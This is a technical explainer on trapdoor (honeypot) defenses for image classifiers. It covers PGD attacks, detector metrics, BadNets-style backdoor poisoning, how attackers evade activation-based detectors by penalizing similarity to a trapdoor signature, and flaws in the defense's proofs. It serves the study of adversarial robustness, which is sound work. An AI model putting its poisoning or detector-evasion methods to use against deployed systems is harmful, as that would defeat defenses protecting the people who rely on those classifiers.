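# Trapdoor and honeypot defenses against adversarial attacks

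## What are adversarial examples, and why would a defender plant a weakness on purpose?

A trapdoor defense protects a neural network by adding a flaw to it. The network's owner trains it to give one particular label whenever an input contains a chosen pattern. Someone who later searches for inputs that fool the network should find this planted flaw before any natural one. The resulting input should then produce activations inside the network that are similar enough to the pattern's for a detector to flag it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues proposed the method for image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020). It is also called a honeypot defense, after the decoy computers that administrators set up for intruders. Attackers who knew of the traps soon found ways around them, but researchers have since applied the idea to text classifiers and language models.

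### How an attacker searches

An image classifier is a function $F_\theta$ that takes an image $x$, represented as a long list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network has several layers between input and output, and each computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers that one inner layer outputs for an image are called its activations, and together they form the image's feature vector.

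A loss function $\ell(F_\theta(x), y)$ measures how poorly the network's output fits a label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90 percent and 4.6 if it is 1 percent. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on correctly labeled images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

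An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, limits the size of the change. In most work on trapdoors, it limits how far any one pixel value may move. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8/255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. People hardly notice a change of that size, but a small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in whichever direction helps.

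The standard way to choose those directions is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the repeated step essentially as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(F_\theta(x^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

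Here $y$ is the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves by the same step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks that took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. A pixel value that starts at 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps, and further upward steps leave it there. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a single step with a much larger budget was enough to cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 percent.

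This version of the attack is untargeted, which means that any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a particular wrong label, the target label $y_t$, and lowers the loss on it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(F_\theta(x^{t}), y_t)\right)\right).$$

(The formula in Shan and colleagues has a plus sign here. Read literally, it would drive the image away from the target.) Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones. They also matter most for trapdoors, because each trapdoor guards one target label.

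Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget. So a defender can predict how well a gradient search will do on an ordinary network, but can hardly predict where it will finish. A trapdoor has to make the end point more predictable.

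Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's architecture and weights, which PGD needs to compute gradients. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defense. A white-box attack isn't necessarily adaptive, because an attacker who can read the weights but doesn't know about the defense will run PGD as usual.

### What a detector adds

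If a classifier has a detector, an attacker's image must both fool the classifier and get past the detector, within the same budget. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose five harmless images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four attack images score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags one harmless image, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20 percent, and three attacks, a detection rate of 75 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero but also lowers the detection rate to 50 percent. Because the threshold affects both rates, a detection rate means little without the corresponding FPR.

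The AUC (area under the curve) sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless input. In the example, the attack scores higher in seventeen of the twenty such pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in practice, because it counts thresholds that nobody would use. For example, at a false positive rate of 5 percent, a service that receives a million harmless images a day would raise 50,000 false alarms daily.

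In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner recommended that authors report at least the detection rate at a 1 percent false positive rate. Their tests of one detector they rebuilt, which reads the classifier's inner layers, show why. It caught 99 percent of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent of harmless images.

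### Backdoors and honeypots

The technique for planting a weakness came from attackers. A backdoor is a rule, learned in training, that assigns any input containing a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a chosen class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a scenario in which a customer pays an outside firm to train a network. The network works well on every test the customer runs but misbehaves when the trigger appears.

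They poisoned the training data without changing the network's architecture. They copied randomly chosen training images, stamped the trigger on each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The network learned its ordinary task, and it also learned to associate the trigger with the false label because the trigger predicted that label so reliably.

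In the digit experiments, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the planted label to at least 99.91 percent of triggered images. They then trained a traffic-sign network with a yellow square as the trigger, stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

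The most useful result for a defender is that Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network's last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing, that became active only when the trigger was present. According to *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), *BadNets* was the first backdoor attack proposed, and people and algorithms can easily find its simple triggers, in the image or in the network's inner representation. That is a liability for an attacker, but a defender who plants the pattern wants it to be easy to recognize.

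The idea of planting a weakness on purpose is much older than deep learning. The National Bureau of Standards' *Glossary for Computer Systems Security* (1976) defines "entrapment" as the deliberate planting of apparent flaws to detect attempted break-ins or to confuse an intruder about which flaws to exploit. Network administrators later built whole machines for this purpose. *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (Provos, 2004) describes a honeypot as a closely monitored computing resource that its owners intend others to probe, attack or compromise. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so every contact is suspicious, and false alarms are rarer than with systems that scan ordinary traffic for signs of intrusion. A honeypot can also reveal a method of attack that its owner has never seen.

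The analogy with a neural network is imperfect. A network honeypot is separate from the machines that do real work, whereas a trapdoor is built into the working classifier, so harmless images pass through the same layers as attacks. The defender has to tell the two apart using a score and a threshold, which brings the problem of false positives. Both kinds of decoy are much less useful once attackers can recognize and avoid them. Attackers routinely run tools that identify the systems they are probing, so Provos took great care to make simulated machines answer network probes exactly as real operating systems would.

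### Why defenders stopped hiding the weaknesses

By 2018 the more obvious defenses had a poor record. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. They distinguished three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, a limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also has the trained detector's parameters. Against a perfect-knowledge attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

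The way they beat a detector called kernel density estimation bears directly on trapdoors, because that detector also reads the network's inner activations. It compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images of the same class, and flags the image if the match is poor. Carlini and Wagner searched for an image $x'$ near the original $x$ by minimizing

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + c\left(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\right).$$

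The term $\ell(x')$ falls as the classifier moves toward the target label. The added term $\ell_2(x')$ makes the detector's score part of the search. It is positive while the image's activations look unusual to the detector, and drops to zero once they look more typical than those of half the training images. The constant $c$ sets the balance between success and visible change. On MNIST the attack worked, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 the added term was unnecessary, since 80 percent of ordinary adversarial examples already looked more typical to the detector than the images they came from.

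Another family of defenses tried to deprive the attacker of useful gradients, an effect known as gradient masking. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), 2018 was a busy year for attacks and defenses, with many new defenses presented at that spring's International Conference on Learning Representations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on designs that broke the gradients, randomized them, or made them vanish or explode.

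Attackers can get around each of these obstacles. If a defense cleans the image before classification with a filter that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the filter as normal when computing the classification, but treat its output as identical to its input when computing the gradient. Because the two are similar, the gradient is only slightly wrong at each step, and over many steps it is good enough. Against a randomized defense, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Four of them, each tested on its own, fell to 0 percent accuracy under attack.

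They also listed five warning signs of spoiled gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one. A defense that shows none of these signs can still be unsound, although researchers began to treat a clean result as proof of soundness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases.

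The two defenses that did not rely on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training, in which the defender generates attacks during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. This helps, but the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still fell from 87.3 percent accuracy on clean images to 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD attack. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past the defense.

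Given this history, Shan and colleagues reasoned that it may be impossible to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, so the defender should plant a weakness that is easier to find than the natural ones and monitor it. Formally, they want a pattern $\Delta$ such that $F_\theta(x + \Delta) = y_t$ for every input $x$. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the target label $y_t$ step by step. If training has created a large new dip in that loss near every image, the attack should settle there, on an image whose activations resemble those that $\Delta$ produces. Shan and colleagues present this account of the loss as a hypothesis and add a formal analysis and experiments.

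Trapdoors address both problems with earlier defenses. They leave the gradients intact, so the repairs that defeated gradient masking don't help the attacker, and a better optimizer may only fall into the trap faster. Carlini and Wagner had concluded that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial examples from natural images. With a trapdoor, the defender creates a distinguishing property in advance, which gives the detector something definite to look for.

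But the model still has its natural weaknesses, so the defense works only while the attacker's search ends in the planted one. An attacker who minimizes only the loss on the target label has no reason to avoid the trapdoor, but adding a penalty for resembling it can steer the search elsewhere, provided that the attacker can work out what to penalize. Carlini and Wagner used this kind of penalty against kernel density estimation. In their basic setting, Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights but neither the training data nor the detector, and they propose replacing the trapdoor and the detector if either leaks. That assumption protects the defense only if the attacker cannot work out the trapdoor from the weights.

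## How is a trapdoor trained into a network and used to flag an attack?

To set a trapdoor, the defender trains an ordinary backdoor into the network, much like the ones Gu and colleagues planted. Shan and colleagues added a record of the activations that the backdoor's trigger pattern produces and a test that compares the activations of incoming images with that record.

### Blending the pattern into an image

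Gu and colleagues stamped their trigger on the image at full strength. A trapdoor pattern is much fainter. If $x$ is a pixel value in the original image, $\delta$ the pattern's value at the same place and $m$ the value of a mask there, the new value is

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\delta.$$

The mask is zero outside the pattern, so the rest of the image is unchanged. Inside the pattern, it equals a constant $\kappa$, the mask ratio. At $\kappa = 1$, the pattern would completely replace that part of the image. Shan and colleagues use 0.1, although their configuration table lists 0.2 for one of the four models, a face recognizer. They write $\Delta$ for the pattern and mask together and $x + \Delta$ for the blended image. This notation is a little misleading because the amount added, $m(\delta - x)$, depends on the original pixel value.

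For example, a white pattern pixel (255) changes a pixel value of 100 to $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 255 = 115.5$, a rise of 15.5. It raises a value of 200 by only 5.5 and a black pixel by 25.5, the largest change possible at this mask ratio.

To protect a single label, Shan and colleagues use a 6-by-6-pixel square of random values in the bottom right corner of the image. On a 32-by-32-pixel color image, the square covers 108 of the 3,072 values. Its size is a compromise, because attackers usually look for small changes and so find a small trapdoor more easily, but a network has trouble learning a pattern that is too small or too faint. Still, a wide range of sizes works. In a 2019 version of the paper, Shan and colleagues varied the square from 1.5 to 87.9 percent of the image and still caught more than 80 percent of attacks. Moving it to 50 random positions also made little difference.

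### Training the network

The network has to do its ordinary job on clean images and output the protected label, $y_t$, on blended ones. Shan and colleagues combine the two aims in one loss:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell(F_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \cdot \ell(F_\theta(x + \Delta), y_t),$$

for training images $x$ whose true label $y$ is not $y_t$. The first term is the usual loss for the correct label. The second is the loss for the planted label on the same image with the pattern blended in, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

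Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 90 percent on a clean image, but gives $y_t$ a probability of 1 percent on the blended copy. With $\lambda = 1$, the two terms are about 0.1 and 4.6, so the next updates will mostly teach the network the pattern. Once both probabilities reach 90 percent, each term is about 0.1 and neither dominates. A larger $\lambda$ would give the trapdoor more weight relative to ordinary accuracy. Shan and colleagues give no value for $\lambda$.

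In practice, Shan and colleagues extend the training set as Gu and colleagues did, with copies that carry the pattern and the label $y_t$. The ratio of these copies to clean images, called the injection ratio, has much the same effect as $\lambda$, because every extra copy adds to the second term. When the ratio was below 0.03, their traffic-sign network didn't learn the trapdoor, so detection failed. In the 2019 version, however, raising the ratio reduced accuracy on clean traffic signs by 2.75 percent in total. For the final design, the paper's text gives a ratio of 0.1 for three models and 0.01 for the face recognizer, but its configuration table gives 0.5 for all four, so anyone reproducing the design has to choose a ratio.

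The defender then checks that accuracy on clean images is close to that of an ordinary network, and that the trapdoor success rate, the share of blended images the network labels $y_t$, is near 100 percent. The success rate was above 97 percent in all the models Shan and colleagues report.

### The signature and the cosine test

After training, the defender blends the pattern into many sample images that the network would not otherwise label $y_t$, runs them through the network and averages their feature vectors. The result is the trapdoor signature,

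$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,g(x + \Delta)\,\right],$$

where $g(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$. By default, Shan and colleagues take it from just before the softmax, the final step that turns the network's scores into probabilities. The first layers are less suitable because they respond mainly to the raw content of each image.

Averaging helps because the images differ, while the pattern changes the activations in roughly the same way in all of them. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) write the feature vector of an image with a trigger as the clean image's feature vector plus a shift. The average over many such images is therefore the average clean feature vector plus the average shift. Abad and colleagues subtract the average clean vector to isolate what they call the backdoor direction. Shan and colleagues don't subtract it, so a harmless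 image can be fairly similar to the signature just because it is typical.

The detector measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the signature and the feature vector of the incoming image $x'$:

$$\cos(g(x'), S_\Delta) = \frac{g(x') \cdot S_\Delta}{\|g(x')\|\,\|S_\Delta\|}.$$

It flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold $\phi_t$.

Three components are enough to show the calculation, though real feature vectors have many more. Suppose the signature is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. A suspect image has the feature vector (2.9, 4.2, 0.3), with length about 5.11. The dot product is $3 \times 2.9 + 4 \times 4.2 + 0 \times 0.3 = 25.5$, so the cosine similarity is $25.5 / (5 \times 5.11)$, or about 0.998. A harmless image has the feature vector (1, 1, 5), with length about 5.20. Its dot product with the signature is 7, which gives a similarity of about 0.27. Any threshold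 between 0.27 and 0.998 separates the two. Doubling every component of the suspect's vector would not change its similarity, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

Shan and colleagues set the threshold using images known to be harmless. They measure how similar these are to images with the pattern and take the $k$th percentile of the similarities, where $1 - k/100$ is the false positive rate they want. For a rate of 5 percent, $k$ is 95, so with 1,000 harmless images the threshold is just below the 50 highest similarities. At 1 percent, only ten images would lie above it, so a few unusual ones could move it noticeably.

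The calibration uses no attack images. The defender can therefore choose the false positive rate in advance, but the detection rate depends on whether attacks produce activations like the signature.

The defender should calibrate on harmless images that the network labels $y_t$, since only images with that label are compared with its signature. These images may well be more similar to the signature than harmless images in general, because their late activations have to lead to the same output.

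### Protecting every label

A trapdoor for one label does nothing about attacks aimed at the others. To protect them all, the defender gives each label $y_t$ its own pattern $\Delta_t$, signature and threshold, and the training loss becomes

$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell(F_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{y_t \neq y} \ell(F_\theta(x + \Delta_t), y_t).$$

An image from CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels and so nine trapdoor terms. An image from YouTube Face, which contains pictures of 1,283 people, has 1,282. At run time, the detector compares an image only with the signature of the label the network assigned to it.

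The network has to tell all these patterns apart, so they can't all be a plain square in the same corner. For each label, Shan and colleagues place five squares of 3 by 3 pixels at random positions in the image and draw each square's brightness independently. If the squares don't overlap, they cover 45 pixels, or 4.4 percent of a 32 by 32 image. In the face images, which are 224 by 224 pixels, the squares are 21 pixels wide and cover the same share.

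Patterns that look different can still produce similar activations. Shan and colleagues believe that trapdoors interfere with one another when there are very many of them. They suggest finding and replacing the patterns that interfere, but did not try it. In the 2019 version's face recognizer with one protected label, harmless images had an average similarity of 0.06 to images with the pattern, and attacks averaged 0.44. With all labels protected, the averages were 0.76 and 0.90, so the gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.14. A threshold of 0.3 would fall between the first two averages, but it would flag nearly everything in the second case, so each model and label needs its own threshold.

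Shan and colleagues estimate that protecting all labels adds at most 50 percent to the training time. The traffic-sign and face networks needed 30 passes through the training data instead of 20, while the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks needed no extra passes. This count does not include the extra images in each pass. At an injection ratio of 0.1, 30 passes through the enlarged set would process 65 percent more images than 20 passes through the original.

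### Can an attacker's change hold the whole trapdoor?

Shan and colleagues tested the defense against six attacks. Four can change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale: PGD, its one-step version (FGSM), and two attacks designed to get past gradient masking (BPDA and SPSA). The other two, CW and Elastic Net, have no fixed limit per pixel and search for the smallest overall change that fools the network.

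The pattern in the earlier example raises a pixel value from 100 to 115.5, but the first four attacks can change a pixel by at most 8, which would bring it only to 108. At a mask ratio of 0.1, the pattern stays within that limit only where its value differs from the original pixel's by 80 or less. A white pattern pixel therefore fits only over pixels with values of 175 or higher, so these four attacks generally cannot reproduce the trapdoor.

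But attacks can change the whole image. If the trapdoor moves each of its 108 values by 15.5, the change has a Euclidean length of $15.5 \times \sqrt{108}$, or about 161. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by 8 makes a change of length $8 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 443. The trapdoor is a smaller change overall, but it is concentrated in a few pixels. PGD has to reach the label $y_t$ with a smaller change to each value, spread over more of the image, and the detector will catch the result only if that change produces activations like those of the full pattern. So the defense needs attacks to match the trapdoor in the network's features, but not necessarily in the pixels. The 2019 version supports this reading. In it, Shan and colleagues report that every attack except CW and Elastic Net failed to preserve even highly obvious trapdoor patterns, yet the detector still caught most of the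 images.

Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor maps many pixel patterns besides the original trigger into one region of feature space. They call these other patterns alternative triggers. To look for them, they ran a PGD-like search that raises the probability of the target label and also pushes the feature vector along the backdoor direction. Ordinary PGD toward the same label, without that push, succeeded about as often, and its changes could end in the same region. They tested four kinds of backdoor, including one that blends a faint pattern over the whole image using the same formula as a trapdoor. Even after standard repairs had cut the original trigger's success to the level of guessing, alternative triggers worked more than 90 percent of the time.

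This helps a defender who wants a trap that attacks can enter from many directions. But it is only a tendency, because ordinary PGD can exploit any weakness in the network, and some paths to $y_t$ may bypass the region.

### The picture of the loss surface

Shan and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis of a new dip in the loss on $y_t$ with a sketch that plots the loss against the input and shows the dip as wide. A downhill search stops in a dip that it can't step out of, even if another dip is deeper. More starting points lead into a wider dip, so width matters to the defender at least as much as depth.

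The 2019 version also has a two-dimensional picture of clusters of training images, each cluster with its own label. Copies of some images are displaced by $\Delta$ and relabeled $y_t$. These copies form a shortcut toward $y_t$, and a search that starts from a new image nearby should move along it. More copies, and more varied ones, should create more shortcuts.

The training loss does not guarantee either picture. Training lowers the loss at $x + \Delta$, where the full pattern is present, but does not constrain the network's behavior between $x$ and $x + \Delta$. If the loss fell only once the pattern was complete, the gradient at $x$ would carry no information about the trapdoor, and PGD would not find it. Both pictures therefore assume that the network also responds to weaker and partial versions of the pattern. The paper's theorems, covered in the next section, are meant to give this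 a firmer basis.

Research on ordinary backdoors offers some independent support. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, on CIFAR-10 networks and recorded which label each attack reached. On a clean network, the attacks were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 11 percent each. On a network with a backdoor, more than 40 percent reached the backdoor's label, whichever label that was. Adversarial examples from the backdoored network also had feature vectors closer to those of images with the trigger than adversarial examples from a clean network did. Mu and colleagues suspect that the attacks activate the same neurons as the trigger because doing so is an easy way to change the output.

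For a linear classifier, they also prove a minimum for the cosine between an attack's change and the trigger. That minimum never exceeds about 0.38, so it does not guarantee a close match. The experiments are better evidence, but a large share of the attacks in them may have ended at other labels. A defender who protected only one label would not catch those attacks.

Some evidence also suggests that the dip is hard to leave. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* adopts the standard assumption that a triggered image keeps the planted label under most small disturbances, since a practical backdoor has to survive image compression and resizing. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that PGD needs substantially more steps to change the label of a triggered image than a clean one. Both are consistent with a wide minimum, but they don't rule out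 other minima within the attacker's reach.

### What the attacker is allowed to know

Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights but not the detector or the training data, so the defender must store the signatures separately from the network. Replacing a leaked trapdoor takes work, since the defender has to train the new pattern into the weights.

Within these limits they define two attackers, and they add a third who knows more:

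- A static attacker doesn't know about the defense and attacks the network as if it were unprotected.
- A skilled attacker knows that the network contains one or more trapdoors and that the detector examines feature vectors, but not the pattern's shape, position or other details.
- An oracle attacker knows the trapdoor exactly, including its shape, position and intensity.

The loss-surface explanation applies to the static attacker. A skilled attacker has a reason to avoid the trapdoor but must first find it. The oracle attacker, who knows the trapdoor pattern, can blend it into any images, run them through the network and average the feature vectors. This closely approximates the signature without access to the detector.

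The skilled and oracle attackers both have the network's weights, so both can compute the feature vector of any image and the gradient of its similarity to any chosen vector. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, describes the two settings as identical except for whether the attacker has the signature, which is a single list of numbers for each protected label.

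## Does the mathematics prove that attackers fall into the trap?

It does not. Shan and colleagues prove two theorems, and both show that an image will fool the classifier if it looks enough like a trapdoored image inside the network. A detector relies on the converse, that any image that fools the classifier will look like a trapdoored image, and neither theorem proves this.

### The two theorems

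The theorems rest on two definitions. A trapdoor $\Delta$ for the label $y_t$ is effective if, for images $x$ that the network does not already label $y_t$,

$$\Pr\left(F_\theta(x+\Delta)=y_t\right)\ge 1-\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is a small number. An attack is any procedure that turns an image $x$ into another image $A(x)$, and it is effective with failure rate $\nu$ if

$$\Pr\left(F_\theta(A(x))=y_t\neq F_\theta(x)\right)\ge 1-\nu.$$

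A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, so these probabilities make sense only as shares of images, which is how the proof treats them. In the networks of the previous section, the trapdoor worked on at least 97 percent of images, so $\mu$ was at most 0.03. Neither definition includes a perturbation budget.

Theorem 1 assumes an effective trapdoor and an attack whose images have nearly the same features as trapdoored ones:

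$$\cos\left(g(A(x)),\,g(x+\Delta)\right)\ge\sigma \quad\text{for every } x,\ \text{with } \sigma \text{ close to } 1.$$

The conclusion is that the attack succeeds on at least a fraction $1-\mu$ of images, as often as the trapdoor does. In the simplest case, the attacker knows the pattern and blends it into the image, so $A(x)=x+\Delta$. The cosine is then 1, and the conclusion merely repeats the definition of an effective trapdoor.

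Theorem 2 allows for attackers whose images differ from the ones the defender trained on. It measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If that distance is at most $\rho$, then

$$\left|P_{\text{attack}}(C)-P_{\text{trap}}(C)\right|\le\rho \quad\text{for every event } C,$$

and the attack succeeds on at least a share $1-(\mu+\rho)$ of the attacker's images. Suppose 10 percent of the defender's photographs show night scenes and 30 percent of the attacker's do, and the two collections are otherwise alike. Then $\rho$ is 0.2. With $\mu$ at 0.03, the guaranteed success rate falls from 97 to 77 percent. This is a cautious figure, since it allows for the trapdoor failing on every one of the extra night scenes.

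### The direction of the implication

Both theorems have the form "if the features match the trapdoor's, the attack works". Detection relies on the converse, "if the attack works, the features match the trapdoor's". The first doesn't imply the second, because an attack might also work with features that don't match the trapdoor's.

In the final version of their paper, Shan and colleagues describe the trapdoor as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for a successful attack. In a paragraph on limitations, they acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that an attacker will always follow the trapdoor, and they use experiments to test whether attackers do. The 2019 version was less careful. It introduced the same analysis by saying that attacks would follow the planted shortcuts "with a very high probability", although the theorem established only that an attacker "can launch" such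 an attack.

On their own, the theorems show a drawback of the defense: the defender has built a network in which almost any image can be turned into a successful attack. All the protection has to come from the detector.

Carlini gives a simple argument for why the reverse implication can fail. Suppose an attacker finds two adversarial examples for the same image whose feature vectors are at right angles, and submits one of them at random. No signature can point the same way as both, so Carlini concludes that the detector will catch at most half of these attacks. That limit is guaranteed only if the threshold is at least about 0.71, because the squares of the signature's cosine similarities to the two vectors add up to at most 1. With a lower threshold, a signature midway between the vectors could catch both. But the theorems don't rule out such a pair of examples, or a single adversarial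 example at right angles to the signature.

### Gaps in the proof

Even in the direction they do run, the theorems have a loose proof. It starts from the assumption that the full pattern changes the label on most images. From this Shan and colleagues infer that the direction from $x$ towards $x+\Delta$ is the "major gradient" for reaching $y_t$, which they write as

$$\Pr_x\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\ln g(x)-\ln g(x+\Delta)\right)\ge\eta\right]\ge 1-\mu.$$

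Here $\eta$ stands for the gradient needed to reach the label $y_t$.

The inference assumes, as the pictures of the loss surface do, that the network also responds to partial patterns. This assumption can fail. For example, the loss on $y_t$ could be 4 at the original image, rise to 5 halfway along, and fall to 0.1 once the pattern is complete. The trapdoor would be fully effective, but the gradient at $x$ would lead an attack away from it. This is the most important gap because ordinary attacks are claimed to drift toward the trapdoor by following gradients, and the proof assumes that the gradients lead there.

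The formula also has two problems. First, a gradient at one point does not determine which label the network gives at another, so no single value of $\eta$ can represent "reaches $y_t$". Second, the formula takes the logarithm of $g(x)$, which is a vector. If the logarithm applies to each component separately, it is undefined wherever a component is zero. This happens routinely in the MNIST network because the second-to-last layer sets every negative value to zero.

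The next step replaces the cosine condition with

$$g(A(x))=g(x+\Delta)+\gamma,\qquad |\gamma|\ll|g(x+\Delta)|,$$

so that the attack's features equal the trapdoor's plus a small residual. Cosine similarity ignores length, however. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a cosine of 1, but the residual between them has length 4.5, nearly as long as the first vector. This can change the label. If the last layer scores $y_t$ by adding the two components and gives a rival label a constant score of 2, then (3, 4) yields $y_t$ by 7 to 2, while (0.3, 0.4) yields the rival by 2 to 0.7.

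Shan and colleagues then state that $\gamma$ does not depend on $x$, so its derivative is zero and it drops out. But $\gamma$ is the difference between two quantities that both depend on $x$, and the attacker computes a new $A(x)$ for each image. Even if $\gamma$ is small, its derivative could be large. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

Finally, the proof replaces one gradient with an approximately equal one inside the probability and keeps the bound $1-\mu$ unchanged. But if many images are just above $\eta$, a small error can push them below it.

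Adding the missing condition makes the conclusion of Theorem 1 correct, and the proof then needs no gradients. The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Let $w_t$ and $w_j$ be the weights for $y_t$ and a rival label $j$, and let $m_j$ be the margin by which $y_t$ beats $j$ on the trapdoored image. A residual $\gamma$ can shrink that margin by at most $\|w_t-w_j\|\,\|\gamma\|$. So if $\|\gamma\|<m_j/\|w_t-w_j\|$ for every rival, the model also labels the attack image $y_t$. The corrected theorem still applies only to images that are already close to the trapdoor in feature space.

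Theorem 1 compares the attack with the same image carrying the pattern, $g(x+\Delta)$, but the detector compares it with the signature, $S_\Delta$, which is an average over many images. If the attack has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the trapdoored image, and the trapdoored image has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the signature, each angle is about 18 degrees. The two angles can add up to 36 degrees, so the guaranteed similarity between the attack and the signature is only 0.805.

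### A loss with two dips

A one-dimensional example shows how a trap can catch every ordinary search and still protect nothing. Suppose the attacker can change a single number $t$, which starts at 0 and must stay between −5 and 5. The loss on the target label is

$$L(t)=\min\left\{\tfrac{1}{16}(t-4)^2,\;\;4(t+2)^2\right\}.$$

The first term is a wide planted dip with its bottom at $t=4$, and the second is a narrow natural dip with its bottom at $t=-2$. The loss is zero at both bottoms. At the start the loss is 1, which for cross-entropy means the target label has a probability of 37 percent. Between the start and the natural dip, the loss rises to a ridge of about 1.78 at $t=-1.33$.

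Let the feature vector turn by 15 degrees for each unit of distance from the planted minimum, so that its similarity to the signature is

$$s(t)=\cos\left(15^\circ\times(4-t)\right).$$

This is 1 at the planted minimum, 0.5 at the start and 0 at the natural minimum. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags everything above $t=0.46$, which includes every point of the planted dip where the target label has a probability above one half. It does not flag the original image.

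The slope at the start is −0.5, so PGD with steps of 0.1 moves right and reaches $t=4$ after 40 steps. The attack fools the classifier, but the detector flags it with a similarity of 1. Repeating the search from the same start always gives the same result, so a defender who tested only this attack would report a detection rate of 100 percent.

An attacker who knows the signature can instead minimize $L(t)+\lambda s(t)$, which penalizes similarity. With $\lambda=4$ the slope at the start becomes $-0.5+0.91=0.41$, so the search moves left. The loss rises on the way up to the ridge, but the penalty falls faster. After 21 steps the search reaches $t=-2.1$, and from then on it alternates between −2.1 and −2.2. At −2.1 the target label has a probability of 96 percent, and the similarity to the signature is only about −0.03, so the detector misses the attack.

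With a weight of $\lambda=1$, the penalized search still ends at $t=4$. It gets over the ridge only when $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 2.6. The natural minimum exists at every value of $\lambda$, so a failed penalized attack is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

In this example, the defender can make the planted dip as wide as the budget allows without changing the natural one, because the loss at $t=-2$ is zero regardless of the first term. The training loss for a trapdoor rewards making one minimum easy to reach, but it does not reward removing the others, which is a separate task.

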